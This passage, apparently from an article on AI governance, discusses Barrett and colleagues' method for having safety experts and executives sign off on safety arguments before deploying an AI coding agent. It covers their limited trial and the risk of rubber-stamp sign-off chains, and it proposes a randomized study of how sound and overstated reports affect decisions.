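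The evidence that this works is still limited. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Four people spent 12 weeks on the exercise, playing the safety experts and the decision maker. Writing the statements made them notice gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the safety argument themselves. The exercise as a whole led them to replace the original decision, whether to deploy the agent, with a less risky one about investing in better controls and more evidence. They wrote tests for the decision maker, but nobody has taken them yet.

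The method could also become a formality. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, and each may sign a statement without checking much. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a decision maker could justify trusting such a chain. It might help to use one of their exercises, which tests whether the decision maker can find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI system.

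Researchers could find out fairly cheaply whether a sound report leads to better decisions. They could randomly assign executives to read either the sound version of the Kestrel report or the overstated one, and ask both groups the five questions and whether they would add the safeguards. A third group could read the sound version and answer the questions before deciding, which would show whether the test itself changes their decisions.
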